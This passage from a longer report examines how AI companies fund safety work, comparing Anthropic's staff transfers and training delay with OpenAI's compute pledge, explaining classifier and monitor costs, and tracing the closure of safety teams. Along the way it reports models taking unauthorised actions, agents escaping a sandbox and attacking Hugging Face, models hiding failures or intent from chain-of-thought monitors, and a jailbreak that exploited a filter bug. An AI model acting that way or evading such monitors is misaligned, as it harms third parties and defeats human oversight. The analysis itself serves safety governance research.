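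OpenAI's researchers probably had many further requests. Experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August 2026, according to the same measurements, and by the middle of the month AI agents were doing 3.1 days of work for every day of human effort. With so many experiments waiting, executives who want a restriction to benefit safety research have to decide in advance that the freed chips will go there, because otherwise the chips will be assigned by the usual ranking.

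### Anthropic's transfers of staff

Anthropic has mostly described its transfers in terms of staff. At the end of August 2026, it disclosed that it had moved around 150 product engineers to its security, reliability and privacy teams. It had also asked researchers from pre-training, the first and largest stage of training a model, to work on safeguards and security. Product teams stopped developing new features in the meantime. Each reassigned team had to meet security criteria before it could return to its previous work, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*.

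*Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the transfer of product engineers had begun in April, months before the company disclosed in July that its models had taken unauthorised actions during cybersecurity tests. After those incidents, Anthropic also paused the riskier kinds of reinforcement learning on unreleased models for several weeks. It told Axios that it needed the time to install real-time monitoring and strengthen its sandboxes.

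On 30 November Dario Amodei announced a larger change at Anthropic. The company had already moved dozens of technical employees to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, mainly from reinforcement learning, pre-training and inference (running finished models). It was now moving more than 100 others, including some senior technical leaders, according to Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. This second group was about 2% of Anthropic's more than 5,000 employees. The effect on research is probably larger than that, because people who can train frontier models are scarce and some of those moving had been leading teams.

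Anthropic also postponed the pre-training of its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Amodei said that no incident prompted the delay and that the company would extend it if it was not satisfied with its progress on safety by January, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. The headline of Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* describes a pause in releases instead, but the article also covers the training delay and notes that Anthropic had continued to release models in recent months.

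Amodei called six weeks substantial, because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. An estimate made a few weeks earlier by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, gives this some support. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year before. At that rate, losing six weeks of progress in late 2026 would equal losing about twelve weeks in late 2025. The real loss is probably smaller, because pre-training is only one part of development and Anthropic can continue the rest.

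The company's shares rose by 15.9% on the Monday of the announcement, according to WPXI. Prices of newly listed companies swing for many reasons, so the rise doesn't prove that shareholders like delays. But a sponsor can use it as a counterexample when colleagues say that the market would never tolerate one.

As with the Astra restriction, it is unclear where the compute freed by the delay went. Because Anthropic reallocates its chips daily, the ones it had planned to use for pre-training in November could have gone to safety experiments, other capability research or paying users. Anthropic did more than OpenAI did with the Astra restriction alone, because it moved people to safety work at the same time. Those people can request compute for their work, though they may not get it.

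### A promised share compared with a transfer

| | OpenAI's pledge, 2023 | OpenAI's slowdown, August 2026 | Anthropic's transfers, April to November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Definition | 20% of the compute secured by July 2023, with no agreed method of counting | Paused training and a shift of resources towards safety | About 150 product engineers, then dozens of technical staff, then more than 100 others |
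| Duration | Four years, with no timetable | Two weeks for the pause in reinforcement learning | Until teams met security criteria, for the product engineers; at least six weeks for the training delay |
| Outside checking | Leaks to journalists and a trial about other matters | Outside groups studied the attack that led to it | METR agreed to review the incidents; evaluators have begun working inside the company |
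| Who chooses the work | Team leaders proposed it, and executives controlled the chips | Executives | Executives, by choosing the teams people join |

The transfers are easier to understand and verify than the pledge. Everyone knows roughly what moving 100 employees means, and the employees would notice if it hadn't happened. Hardly anyone at OpenAI could have seen whether a fifth of the 2023 compute had gone to alignment, and the people who worked on alignment couldn't find out how to calculate the share. A transfer can still be less than it seems, for instance if people change teams on paper but spend half their week helping their old colleagues.

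Anthropic's three groups should not be added together, because some of the product engineers may have met their criteria and returned to product work before the November transfer started, and some people may belong to more than one group. Announcements of arrivals therefore don't show how many people worked on safety at the end of the year. An outsider would need a count of current staff.

The pledge was stronger on duration, at least in theory, because four years is long enough for a research programme that may fail several times before it succeeds. Most of the 2026 measures responded to urgent problems and lasted weeks. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Nolan that the pauses were a good first step but that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing", "not just ad hoc decisions to slow down". Staffing needs to be predictable too, because a researcher can't plan a two-year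 study around colleagues who may leave as soon as their old team needs them.

Anthropic's delay also depends on results. Amodei has said that training will wait until the company is satisfied with its progress, whereas OpenAI promised an amount of compute, which it could in principle have spent entirely on work that made nobody safer. Anthropic's condition gives managers a reason to care whether the safety work succeeds, but Anthropic itself decides when the condition is met. A company under pressure to start training could lower its standard without announcing it.

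Independent evaluators could check that judgement. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, writes that Anthropic has begun working with evaluators placed inside the company, one of several measures he also wants written into law. Their access appears to be narrower than he first proposed. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, praises the commitment but says the AI companies are not giving evaluators everything an employee could see, partly to protect their intellectual property.

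METR's researchers reviewed internal data and interviewed staff to estimate how fast Anthropic's models were improving. Checking a transfer of resources would require only part of that access. The researchers could use the same methods to find out how many people had moved, what they were doing three months later and how much compute they had. Nobody could have checked the 2023 pledge this way without first getting OpenAI to define the 20%.

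### Do transfers help projects that researchers start?

Some of the 2026 transfers would do little for the researcher with the coding test. A product engineer who joins a security team has a list of problems to fix. Anthropic said it had found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. This work is important, but it leaves an engineer little time to help with someone else's experiment. The criteria for returning to product work also discourage such help, because engineers who want their old jobs back will concentrate on whatever the criteria cover. Workers in Holmstrom and Milgrom's model likewise concentrate on the task that earns a bonus.

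The November transfers look more promising for her. She needs two colleagues who know the training code, and dozens of people at Anthropic have moved from pre-training, reinforcement learning and inference to teams that work on alignment and monitoring. They had reason to turn her down when they worked on capabilities, but her test may now be part of their job. They also know which records of a training run exist and whom to ask for them.

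The senior technical leaders could be even more useful, because a safety group with several people the rest of the company already respects has more potential sponsors and can survive the loss of one. Superalignment depended on one influential person and suffered when he lost his influence. But new leaders may also bring their own plans. If those plans fill the available time, a researcher who has worked on safety for years might have to explain her project to a manager who is new to the subject.

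Moving people into a safety group without adding compute can make competition for compute worse. If a group grows from 50 people to 100 and its compute stays the same, each person's share falls by half, and the newcomers are used to running large experiments. Superalignment couldn't get enough compute for 25 people. A researcher whose company announces a transfer has reason to ask whether the group's compute will also grow, and whether her own manager will control any of the increase.

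Conditions on training may help her more than extra colleagues would. When a company can't start its next model until it is satisfied with its safeguards, capability staff have a direct interest in seeing the safety work finished. Jakub Pachocki expects something similar across the industry. According to The Next Web, he argued in an essay accompanying OpenAI's measurements that confidence in monitoring will increasingly determine how fast AI progresses. This resembles the case in the two-task example where work on one task makes the other easier.

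Work that helps satisfy the condition gets most of the advantage. If executives are worried about models hiding their failures, the coding test could quickly become a higher priority. A study of a danger outside the requirements would gain nothing and might lose people to more urgent work. This would probably have been true of Superalignment's research on systems that did not exist yet.

Employees can also influence these decisions together. In 2026, more than 1,100 people at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta signed an open letter asking the US government to help build a way of slowing frontier AI development if necessary. Nolan reports that some in the industry saw the training pauses as a direct result. The security incidents explain the pauses at least as well, since both companies had urgent repairs to make. The letter concerned the pace of the whole industry and would not have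 secured chips for any particular project.

Anthropic is also trying a measure that reserves time instead of compute. After it trains a model that advances the frontier, the company will wait 14 days before using that model for research on improving future AI systems, according to Mathur. Security, alignment and safety research can begin as soon as the company clears the model for internal use. If it clears the model on the fourth day, safety researchers will have ten days with it before capability researchers can use it for theirs. The coding test needs several weeks of compute, so the researcher couldn't finish it in that time, but she could run a smaller version and take the result to whoever decides on the rest of the compute.

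## How a safety tool gets into production and who bears its cost

Suppose the researcher runs the smaller version of her coding test and finds that the new model does hide its failures. Her result covers one model, tested in a sandbox over a few days. To catch the same behaviour later, the company needs a *safeguard*, such as a check that every new model must pass or a monitor that watches the model in use. Safeguards have *overhead*, meaning the extra compute, delay or wrongly refused requests that they add to the system they protect. Somebody has to bear that overhead for as long as the safeguard runs, even after the experiment has ended.

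### From a result to a safeguard

The researcher first has to reproduce her result in realistic conditions on the model the company intends to use. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes tests of GPT-6.2 for a very similar problem, in which a model conceals or misrepresents obstacles that keep it from finishing a task. It warns that a test environment that seemed real to one generation of models may be obviously artificial to the next. Models don't always behave better when they suspect a test. In one OpenAI study, models that often reasoned about the test itself respected warnings more often in production than in comparable tests. Models with better test scores still tended to do better in production, so the tests remained useful for comparing models.

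She also has to measure errors on ordinary traffic, where the behaviour is rare. Suppose a monitor catches 90% of sessions with hidden failures and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. If half the sessions in her experiment contain a hidden failure, about 99% of the alerts are correct. If only one in 1,000 real sessions contains one, then 100,000 sessions produce 90 correct alerts and 999 false ones, so only about one alert in 12 is correct.

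Delay matters most for a filter that sits between the model and its user. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) trained a filter to judge answers from Anthropic's Claude after every token (a word or piece of a word) and stop them partway if needed, so that answers could still appear word by word. The code around a filter also needs testing. One tester seemed to have defeated an early version completely, but a programming error had helped by letting through up to 128 more tokens after the filter raised a flag.

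Someone has to fix errors like this at any hour, so a safeguard needs a team that is responsible for it and includes engineers. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a later version of the same filters and lists what each of its 29 authors did. Fourteen worked on infrastructure, one helped monitor the filters on real traffic and three provided management support. Mrinank Sharma, the first author of the original paper, wrote most of the second but has since left Anthropic, which would have made the filters hard to maintain if only he had known how to run them.

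The owning team then needs a permanent compute allocation. A manager's flexible pool can cover an experiment, but a monitor uses chips every day, and the most when the model is busiest and everyone else wants chips too.

Changes to a model can also weaken a monitor. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) studies two indirect signs of how hard a model's written reasoning is to monitor. The first is how much the model can do without writing its reasoning out, which increases with better base models and some changes in architecture. The second is how well the model can control what it writes, which reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data can increase. The researchers call these measures imperfect, but they expect more intelligent models to be harder to monitor in this way. A version of the coding test that compares a model's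 reasoning with its final report could therefore get worse even if nobody changes the test.

Finally, the company has to decide who may switch the safeguard off. This can be justified, for instance when a monitor crashes or when researchers need an unguarded model for comparison. If the product team can decide alone, it may be tempted to switch the safeguard off in the week of a launch. Requiring agreement from the team that owns the safeguard is slower, but it gives a say to someone who has no launch deadline. A safeguard can also be off without anyone having decided it should be. The July attack on Hugging Face began in cybersecurity evaluations where OpenAI's monitors for misaligned behaviour were not running, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI*, an account of the company's later disclosures.

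### How Anthropic made its filters cheaper

Constitutional Classifiers are AI models that screen requests and answers for dangerous content, such as help making chemical weapons. Another model generates their training examples from a "constitution", a written list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. Sharma and colleagues developed the classifiers under Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, so they could point to an existing company commitment when they needed support.

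For *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Anthropic invited 405 people to try to break a prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a *universal jailbreak*, a method that gets past the safeguards on nearly every question in a dangerous field. In an estimated 3,000-plus hours of attempts, nobody got answers to all ten test questions with even half the detail an unguarded model would give. But the prototype refused far too many harmless requests, and the paper describes the compute overhead as high.

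An improved version blocked more than 95% of attacks in automated tests, compared with 14% for the model without filters. It increased inference compute by 23.7% and the share of Claude.ai requests refused by 0.38 percentage points, or 3,800 more refusals per million requests. This version had passed only automated tests, but the strongest evidence from human attackers came from the earlier version, which was too intrusive for general use.

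In 2025 Sharma and colleagues judged that the system could be deployed despite these drawbacks. A year later Cunningham and colleagues, including Sharma, wrote that the same drawbacks had "limited the deployment viability" of the system, and they reported new weaknesses in it. They first tried a single classifier that checks the request and the answer together. It worked better but used 50% more compute, so they looked for ways to reduce that. The table compares their four designs. A high-risk weakness in the table is an attack that got detailed answers to more than five of the dangerous test questions.

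| Design | Compute cost, first design = 100 | High-risk weaknesses per million attempts | Production requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate filters for requests and answers | 100 | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| One classifier that reads both | 150 | 8.9 | 0.038% |
| A small classifier first, a larger one for suspicious cases | 27.8 | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| A probe first, then the probe and a classifier together | 3.5 | 5.1 | 0.050% |

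Most of the later savings come from using the large classifier less often. In the third design, the large classifier costs about three times as much per exchange as the small one. If the small one costs 1 unit and passes on 10% of traffic, the average cost is 1 + 0.1 × 3 = 1.3 units, compared with 3 for sending everything to the large one. The fourth design replaces the small classifier with a *probe*, a simple calculation on the internal activity that the protected model produces anyway. The probe costs almost nothing and passes on about 5.5% of traffic, so the average falls to 0.055 × 3 = 0.165 units. This is about one-eighth of the third design's cost, which matches the saving Cunningham and colleagues report. An earlier Anthropic study found that a separate filter model could add about 25% to inference costs and that reusing the main model's own computations could cut this sharply.

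Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports a compute overhead of roughly 1% for the final design on Claude Opus 4.0 traffic. For a company that spends $100 million a year on running a model, the filter would cost about $1 million, compared with $23.7 million at an overhead of 23.7%. A product manager has good reason to ask which models need a filter that costs $23.7 million, but would find it hard to justify leaving a model unprotected to save $1 million in compute. The percentage would be larger for a cheaper model, because the second-stage classifier costs the same whichever model it protects.

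Some of the other improvements are less certain. Anthropic says refusals fell by 87%, from 0.38% to 0.05%. However, Cunningham and colleagues measured only 0.073% for their own version of the older design, which would make the fall about a third. They measured the 0.05% in a month-long shadow deployment on Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic, a trial in which a system normally scores real requests without acting on them. The average also doesn't show who gets refused. In earlier tests, the probe flagged more harmless scientific requests than the separate classifiers did, so chemists and biology students may receive many of the mistaken refusals.

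The evidence on security rests on small numbers. Testers found one high-risk weakness in about 198,000 attempts on the final design. At the first design's rate they would have found about four, so the final design is probably more secure, but the difference could be partly luck. Testers in the bounty programme found no universal jailbreak for the third or fourth design, though experts working outside the programme found some for the third, with a lot of effort and automated tools.

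The probe is probably also harder to maintain. It reads the internal activity of one model, so engineers have to train a new probe when that model is replaced. They can more easily move a classifier that reads only text to the next model. The team that owns the probe needs fewer chips to run it each day, but has more work before each launch.

### OpenAI's monitoring and the 20% figure

OpenAI's monitoring also started small. By March 2026 the company was reviewing its internal coding agents' completed sessions and sending suspicious cases to people, according to IT Brief UK's *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (2026). After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI extended monitoring much further.

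According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August 2026, the company now requires monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools, for any model at least as capable as one called Sol, and whenever anyone runs Astra with tools. When the system detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. If they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. The post doesn't specify who may switch off the monitor.

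OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) followed in October and described a layered system similar to Anthropic's. Probes screen traffic first, an AI reviewer reads what they flag, and more expensive agents investigate the cases that remain suspicious. OpenAI also sends the reviewer a random 5% of the traffic that the probes have passed, in case they missed something. Frontier reinforcement learning and internal Codex traffic, the most sensitive work, skip the probes and go straight to the AI reviewer, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents*. The probes therefore do less to reduce the cost of monitoring that work.

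In August OpenAI estimated the overhead at "roughly 20% of the inference compute being monitored", with large differences between workloads. This doesn't mean that monitoring adds 20% to everything the company does. If monitored inference makes up a fraction *f* of total compute, the total rises by 0.2*f*:

- If *f* is 0.1, total compute rises by 2%.
- If *f* is 0.5, it rises by 10%.
- If *f* is 1, it rises by 20%.

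The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* points out that OpenAI did not say what share of its compute it monitors. The share is smaller than a list of monitored training runs might suggest, because reinforcement learning also uses compute to update the model, which isn't inference.

A company that can't get more chips has to do less work when it adds monitoring. If half its compute goes to monitored inference, each unit of work now takes 1.1 units of compute, so the same chips do about 9% less work.

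### Who pays

An OpenAI spokesperson told The Register that monitoring was an internal research cost that the company would not pass on to customers, according to The Next Web. Much of the monitored work, such as training runs and evaluations, has no customer to bill. But the reported statement does not specify which team inside OpenAI has fewer resources as a result.

In the earlier example with 100 units of compute, projects A, B and C use 50, 30 and 20, and the safety project D gets nothing. Suppose all of A's work is inference that needs monitoring at 20% overhead. If the monitoring compute comes out of A's own 50 units, A can do 41.7 units of work and spends the other 8.3 on monitoring. The project lead then has a strong reason to make the monitor more efficient, but an equally strong reason to ask for an exemption or to argue that some of her experiments don't really involve tools.

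If the company supplies the monitor's compute centrally, A keeps its 50 units and the monitor needs another 10. A's lead has much less reason to resist, but also less reason to care whether the monitor wastes compute. In a strict ranking, the 10 units come from C, the lowest-ranked project with any compute. If the company has reserved 10 units for safety, executives might take the monitor's compute from that reserve. The company could then report that 10% of its compute goes to safety, even though D still gets nothing.

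It is probably better to pay for a new safeguard from a central budget, because the people who must install it then have no budget reason to refuse. Once the safeguard works, charging part of its overhead to the teams that use the model would encourage them to help make it cheaper, provided they can't decide on their own what the safeguard covers. The same arrangement would suit the coding test if it became a monitor.

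Wrongful refusals affect users and the product team no matter whose budget pays for a filter's compute. If a filter wrongly refuses a chemistry student's question, for example, the student goes without an answer and the product team gets the complaint. This could explain why Cunningham and colleagues put so much work into keeping refusals low as well as cutting compute.

### Cheaper tools or a recent incident?

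Anthropic's filters support the view that companies adopt safety tools faster when the tools' computing overhead falls. The case for using the filters widely became much stronger once their overhead fell to about 1%. But Anthropic had already funded the development of a version with 23.7% overhead, and its researchers then tried a design with even more. The two papers give expected misuse and newly discovered weaknesses, rather than an accident, as reasons for the work. Anthropic's published commitment to prevent misuse gave it a reason to continue before the overhead fell.

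The incident explanation fits OpenAI's monitoring better. The company had a working monitor months before the attack but left some evaluations uncovered. After the attack, it accepted an overhead of about 20%, close to the figure that Cunningham and colleagues regard as an obstacle. But the attack was not the only trigger, because OpenAI added the rule for all use of Astra with tools in response to what the model might be able to do, before the model had caused any known accident.

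Anthropic's filters also run on customers' requests, where extra cost affects prices or profit, while OpenAI's 20% overhead applies to internal research. OpenAI might have resisted the same overhead on ChatGPT even after an attack. Two companies are too few to separate the effect of the incident from the effect of who bears the cost. It seems likely that an incident or a prior commitment persuades executives to fund a safety tool at all, and that its cost then determines how much they cover.

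In the early AI fairness studies reviewed by Deng and colleagues, developers who tested for fairness at all typically did so because of a public incident or because one person pushed for it. One study found that employees were told to "respond to, and ideally avoid, public calamities" rather than actively look for harmful bias. This motive can fade once people forget the incident, so the owner of a monitor that uses a lot of compute has good reason to reduce its overhead while executives still remember why they approved it. If OpenAI monitored half its compute, cutting the overhead on that half from 20% to 5% would reduce the overhead across all its compute from 10% to 2.5%.

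A monitor can also earn support by catching something. OpenAI replayed the records of the July attack through its new system, which raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents first escaped and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face's systems. Diario TI notes that no independent validation of the replay has appeared. The engineers also knew what the attack looked like when they improved the system. A September case is more convincing because the incident was new. A model in training reached the internet through a loophole, the monitors flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later.

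### Tools that become part of normal work

Practitioners often find that safety work lasts longer when it is part of the normal process of building and releasing a product. One study reviewed by Deng and colleagues found that fairness testing had become "habitual" for some developers, especially where their organisations helped them learn the tools. Deng and colleagues recommend safeguards that fit into existing workflows over separate tools that someone has to remember to use. There is still little evidence that this makes safety work last, and they call for more research that follows organisations over time.

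A formal requirement needs staff to carry it out. Companies in finance, human resources and healthcare often made fairness testing mandatory but rarely assigned people with the expertise to do it, so the work stayed improvised. Documentation also suffered because ownership was unclear and models changed faster than people could update the records. If the coding test becomes a compulsory step before release and nobody maintains it, engineers will keep running it long after it has stopped detecting problems.

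The main objection to building a safety tool into normal work is that the people who run it may want it to find nothing. Some practitioners in the review worried that documentation could become a compliance exercise. A training team that runs the coding test on its own model could choose easy cases or raise the threshold for what counts as a failure, without meaning to deceive anyone. Companies face the same problem when they choose between central and embedded safety teams.

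Monitors also carry a technical risk. Earlier OpenAI research, quoted by The Next Web, found that chain-of-thought monitoring "can cause a model to hide its intent". This can happen when developers train a model to produce reasoning that the monitor approves of, because the model may learn to leave the evidence out of its reasoning and continue the bad behaviour. A training team under pressure to reduce alerts could train a model this way by accident. OpenAI says it evaluates how easy its models are to monitor during training and before deployment, which should help it notice the problem.

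One group can run a safety tool while another checks it. Anthropic's engineers run the filters, but outside testers attacked them through the bounty programme, and government institutes in Britain and the United States tested several versions. On a smaller scale, the researcher could arrange for the training team to run her test automatically on every new model, while a separate safety group sets the pass mark and keeps some of the test cases secret from the training team.

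## Why safety teams are reorganised or closed, and what survives

The group that sets the pass mark for the coding test may be closed while the test is still in use. Between May 2024 and February 2026, OpenAI closed three teams that worked on long-term safety or the company's mission, and in August 2026 it denied having closed a fourth. Companies usually explain such closures briefly, and some of the work continues under another name.

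### Five causes and the evidence for each

Suppose the researcher's test has grown into a team of five who look for hidden failures in every new model. A year later, an executive moves all five into other teams and says this will integrate safety with research.

The executive may have acted because the team's sponsor left. If so, the team's requests for compute and staff would have gone well until the departure and badly afterwards, and the sponsor's other projects would have suffered too.

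If a company closes a safety team because it has narrowed its strategy, it will also close projects unrelated to safety around the same time. OpenAI cut back its Sora video app and its robotics team in the same year that it closed Mission Alignment, so a list of closed safety teams doesn't prove that the company singled out safety. Proving that would require comparing how often safety teams and other teams close.

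The easiest explanation to check is that two teams were merged to avoid duplication. If that is true, the teams were running similar tests before the merger, and the merged team should cover at least as much as both did. If it runs fewer tests with fewer people, the company was saving money.

Executives might also close a team because its findings had harmed the business, for instance by delaying a launch. Signs of this would include the team losing access to new models, or disputes over publication, soon after an unwelcome result. This is hard to prove, because executives would have a strong reason to give another explanation. The timing isn't proof either, because an accident can give a company good reasons to reorganise just when a team has the most to report.

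Sometimes a team has finished its work. If the coding test runs automatically, has a permanent owner and still catches new kinds of hidden failure, it may no longer need five people. The team's leader would probably agree that the job was done, and could point to a goal she had written down in advance.

A team can be reorganised or closed for several reasons at once. A sponsor's departure may give executives an opportunity to merge the team into another, as they already wanted to do, so it helps to ask whether the team would have survived if the sponsor had stayed.

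### Four closures

| Team | Founded | Task | Leader or sponsor | Ended | Stated reason | Where people and work went |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, AGI Readiness | By 2024 | Advise on preparing for artificial general intelligence (AGI) | Miles Brundage | October 2024 | Brundage left to work independently | Economists to the chief economist; some projects to Mission Alignment; other staff to various teams |
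| OpenAI, Mission Alignment | September 2024 | Promote the company's mission that AGI should benefit everyone | Joshua Achiam, whose appointment Sam Altman announced | February 2026 | Routine reorganisation | Seven staff to other teams; Achiam became chief futurist |
| Microsoft, Ethics and Society | Before 2020 | Help product teams apply the company's responsible-AI principles | Leaders of Microsoft's AI organisation | March 2023 | Company-wide job cuts | Most staff had moved in 2022; the last few lost their jobs |
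| Meta, Responsible AI | About 2019 | Find and reduce harms such as bias in Meta's AI | Joaquin Quiñonero Candela in its early years | November 2023 | To bring staff closer to product development | Most staff to generative AI, others to AI infrastructure |

OpenAI's AGI Readiness team had been losing responsibilities before its leader, Brundage, left. Meyer (2024), in *OpenAI suffers departure of yet another AI safety expert*, reports that Brundage's job shrank from a broad mix of safety testing and governance research to only superhuman AI. Meanwhile, OpenAI had hired well-connected policy specialists to lead related subjects, and one of them, the new chief economist Ronnie Chatterji, took over the team's economists. Meyer speculates that losing them may have finally led Brundage to leave, but Brundage did not respond to his questions.

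Brundage wanted more independence and more freedom to publish. He also wrote that neither OpenAI nor any other frontier developer was ready for AGI, so he did not think the task was finished. His departure may have determined when the team closed, but OpenAI could have promoted a colleague if it had wanted to keep the team. The earlier transfers suggest that executives already preferred to divide the work.

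Mission Alignment's closure is harder to blame on a lost sponsor. Altman announced Achiam's appointment in September 2024 and was still chief executive when the team closed. Achiam was still at the company too, and Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reports that he took a new title as part of the change. According to Gizmodo, he resigned in July 2026, about five months later.

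Mission Alignment did quite different work from Superalignment, though Gizmodo and The Next Web both describe it as a successor. Superalignment ran technical experiments on controlling AI systems, while Mission Alignment promoted the company's purpose. Mission Alignment's link to AGI Readiness is better documented, because Brundage told colleagues that he was working with Achiam to transfer some projects. Counting all these groups as "safety teams" makes the closures look more uniform than they were.

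Microsoft reduced its Ethics and Society team in stages. The journalists Zoë Schiffer and Casey Newton reported in 2023 that the team had about 30 members in 2020 and about seven after a reorganisation in October 2022. At the time of the reorganisation, an executive told staff that Microsoft's leaders wanted to get OpenAI's models to customers very quickly. This suggests the company's strategy changed several months before the job cuts that officially ended the team. Microsoft kept its Office of Responsible AI, which writes company-wide rules, and said it was spending more on responsible AI overall.

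In November 2023, The Information reported that Meta had disbanded its team. Most of the staff moved to generative AI, where Meta was putting much more effort that year. The move fits both a narrower strategy and Meta's stated wish to bring the staff closer to products. Their later work would help show which explanation is right. Meta's reason was probably sincere if they were still testing models for harm a year later, but if most of them were building ordinary product features, Meta had cut the safety work and kept the staff for other work.

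None of these cases shows that executives closed a team because they disliked its findings. Proving that would require dated messages and records of refused requests, which companies rarely release.

### The dispute over OpenAI's Preparedness team

OpenAI set up its Preparedness team in late 2023 to track and reduce catastrophic risks from its most capable models, including help with cyberattacks and with biological or nuclear weapons. The team changed leaders often. In July 2024, OpenAI moved the team's head, the MIT professor Aleksander Mądry, to research on AI reasoning. Candela, who had earlier led Meta's Responsible AI team, replaced him, and Tejal Patwardhan managed the daily work.

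Candela left the post after about eight months. In April 2025 the newsletter Obsolete reported that he was now, in his own words, an "intern" on an OpenAI healthcare team. A spokesperson told the newsletter that several teams now shared the preparedness work and that the Safety Advisory Group, the internal panel that reviews safeguards, had taken over all governance. OpenAI was therefore already describing preparedness as work shared between teams more than a year before the dispute.

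The company hired Dylan Scandinaro from Anthropic in February 2026 to lead the team, according to Adnkronos' *OpenAI scioglie il team che si occupa delle IA ribelli*. A researcher who began a two-year study under Mądry at the end of 2023 would have had to persuade a new head to support it in July 2024, and would have lost that head the following March.

In August 2026, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the Preparedness team at the end of July. Senior staff in existing teams had taken over areas such as cybersecurity and biological risk, and Scandinaro was staying to work on self-improving AI systems. The company described the change as "streamlining" (Dent, 2026, *OpenAI reportedly disbanded its preparedness team as part of a 'streamlining' process*). Greg Brockman, quoted by CTech, explained the change by saying that more capable models needed stronger protections, and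 he promised a "deeper integration" of safety and security work with research and model development.

An OpenAI spokesperson then told both ETV Bharat and The Next Web, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team", and said that research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all reported to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. The Next Web added the denial to its article, *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (Constantin, 2026), and admitted that it should have asked OpenAI for comment before publishing. It also pointed out that nobody disputed the division of work among senior staff. The Financial Times had not withdrawn its report.

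Both accounts may be accurate, because "team" can mean a unit on an organisation chart or a group of people who share a job. If OpenAI abolished Preparedness's own head, positions and budget, it disbanded the unit, which is what matters to someone asking for staff. If the people who assessed catastrophic risks still do so and still answer to one executive, OpenAI can reasonably say that the team exists.

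Scandinaro's move is consistent with either meaning. AI self-improvement is one of the three areas that OpenAI listed, so he may well be the research leader for it. If so, he would have gone from being responsible for every catastrophic risk to being responsible for one, and Jain would be responsible for all of them. That would not be entirely new, since her predecessor, Johannes Heidecke, had overseen preparedness evaluations as part of his job, according to The Next Web.

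The spokesperson's statement doesn't mention a head of Preparedness, a budget or a number of positions. Those details, and the name of whoever combines the separate findings into one judgement about a model, would mostly settle the dispute. On the public evidence, OpenAI probably ended Preparedness as a separately led unit but kept at least much of its work going. Constantin writes that nobody seems to have lost a job.

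The change looked worse because it came only weeks after OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face, but at least part of the reorganisation began before the attack. On 10 July the press reported the merger of safety and research under Mia Glaese, and OpenAI dates the attack to 11–13 July. The later step may have been a response to the attack or the next stage of an existing plan. Axios attributes that summer's wider personnel changes mainly to strategy ahead of the company's flotation, and cites a Wired report that the reorganisation of the alignment teams was "messy".

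The new structure could leave gaps between subjects. The coding test checks whether models conceal their failures, which does not clearly fall under cybersecurity, biology or self-improvement. A head of Preparedness could have decided that the test belonged to her team. Now the three specialists may each tell a researcher that it is someone else's job, and the researcher then has to persuade Jain or an alignment team to take it. Jain could prevent this by assigning every risk to a named person, including risks that cross subject boundaries.

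### Central teams and embedded staff

The disagreement is partly about whether safety specialists should work in a *central team* with its own head and budget, or as *embedded staff* in the teams that build models or products.

A central team's main advantage is independence. Its head can say that a model isn't ready without asking the manager whose launch would slip. A separate budget also lets the board or an outside evaluator see whether the company has cut safety spending. When the company misses a risk, it is clear who was responsible for finding it, provided the team had the resources and authority to look.

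An embedded specialist can raise a problem while the design is still easy to change. The ethics staff whom Ali and colleagues interviewed often came in too late to do this, but someone who sits with the training team may hear about the plan months earlier. She is also more likely to have access to the unreleased model and its training records, and her colleagues may adopt a tool more readily if she helped them build it and fixes it when it breaks.

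A safety specialist on a product team may report to a manager whose bonus or promotion depends on the launch. She may soften a warning to stay on good terms with the people she works with every day. Her manager can also assign her to urgent product work, one week at a time, until little of her safety job is left, and nobody would announce that as a closure.

All four teams in the table had a name and a leader, so journalists could find out that they had closed. An embedded specialist who stops doing safety work seldom makes the news, so the table can't show that central teams are less durable than embedded safety work. It does show that having a separate team is not enough to protect the work. The executives who could overrule each team's advice could also close the team.

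Microsoft's Ethics and Society team was separate from the product teams, but its job was to work closely with them. Microsoft closed it and kept the office that wrote the rules, so product designers still had principles to follow but fewer specialists to help apply them to a particular product. An AI company could make the same mistake by requiring the coding test but letting its maintainers go.

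Meta's transfer is closer to a real test of embedding. If the argument for embedding is right, the former Responsible AI staff should have influenced Meta's generative AI models earlier than they could from outside. The number of people transferred shows only that they had the opportunity. Evidence that they did would include design changes they proposed before training, or releases that managers delayed on their advice.

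The economists from AGI Readiness moved together under a senior executive whose job covered their subject, whereas OpenAI distributed the remaining staff among other teams. This gave the economists an advantage, because a group that moves together keeps its shared knowledge and has a better chance of finishing a study. Someone who moves alone has to persuade a new manager that her old project still matters.

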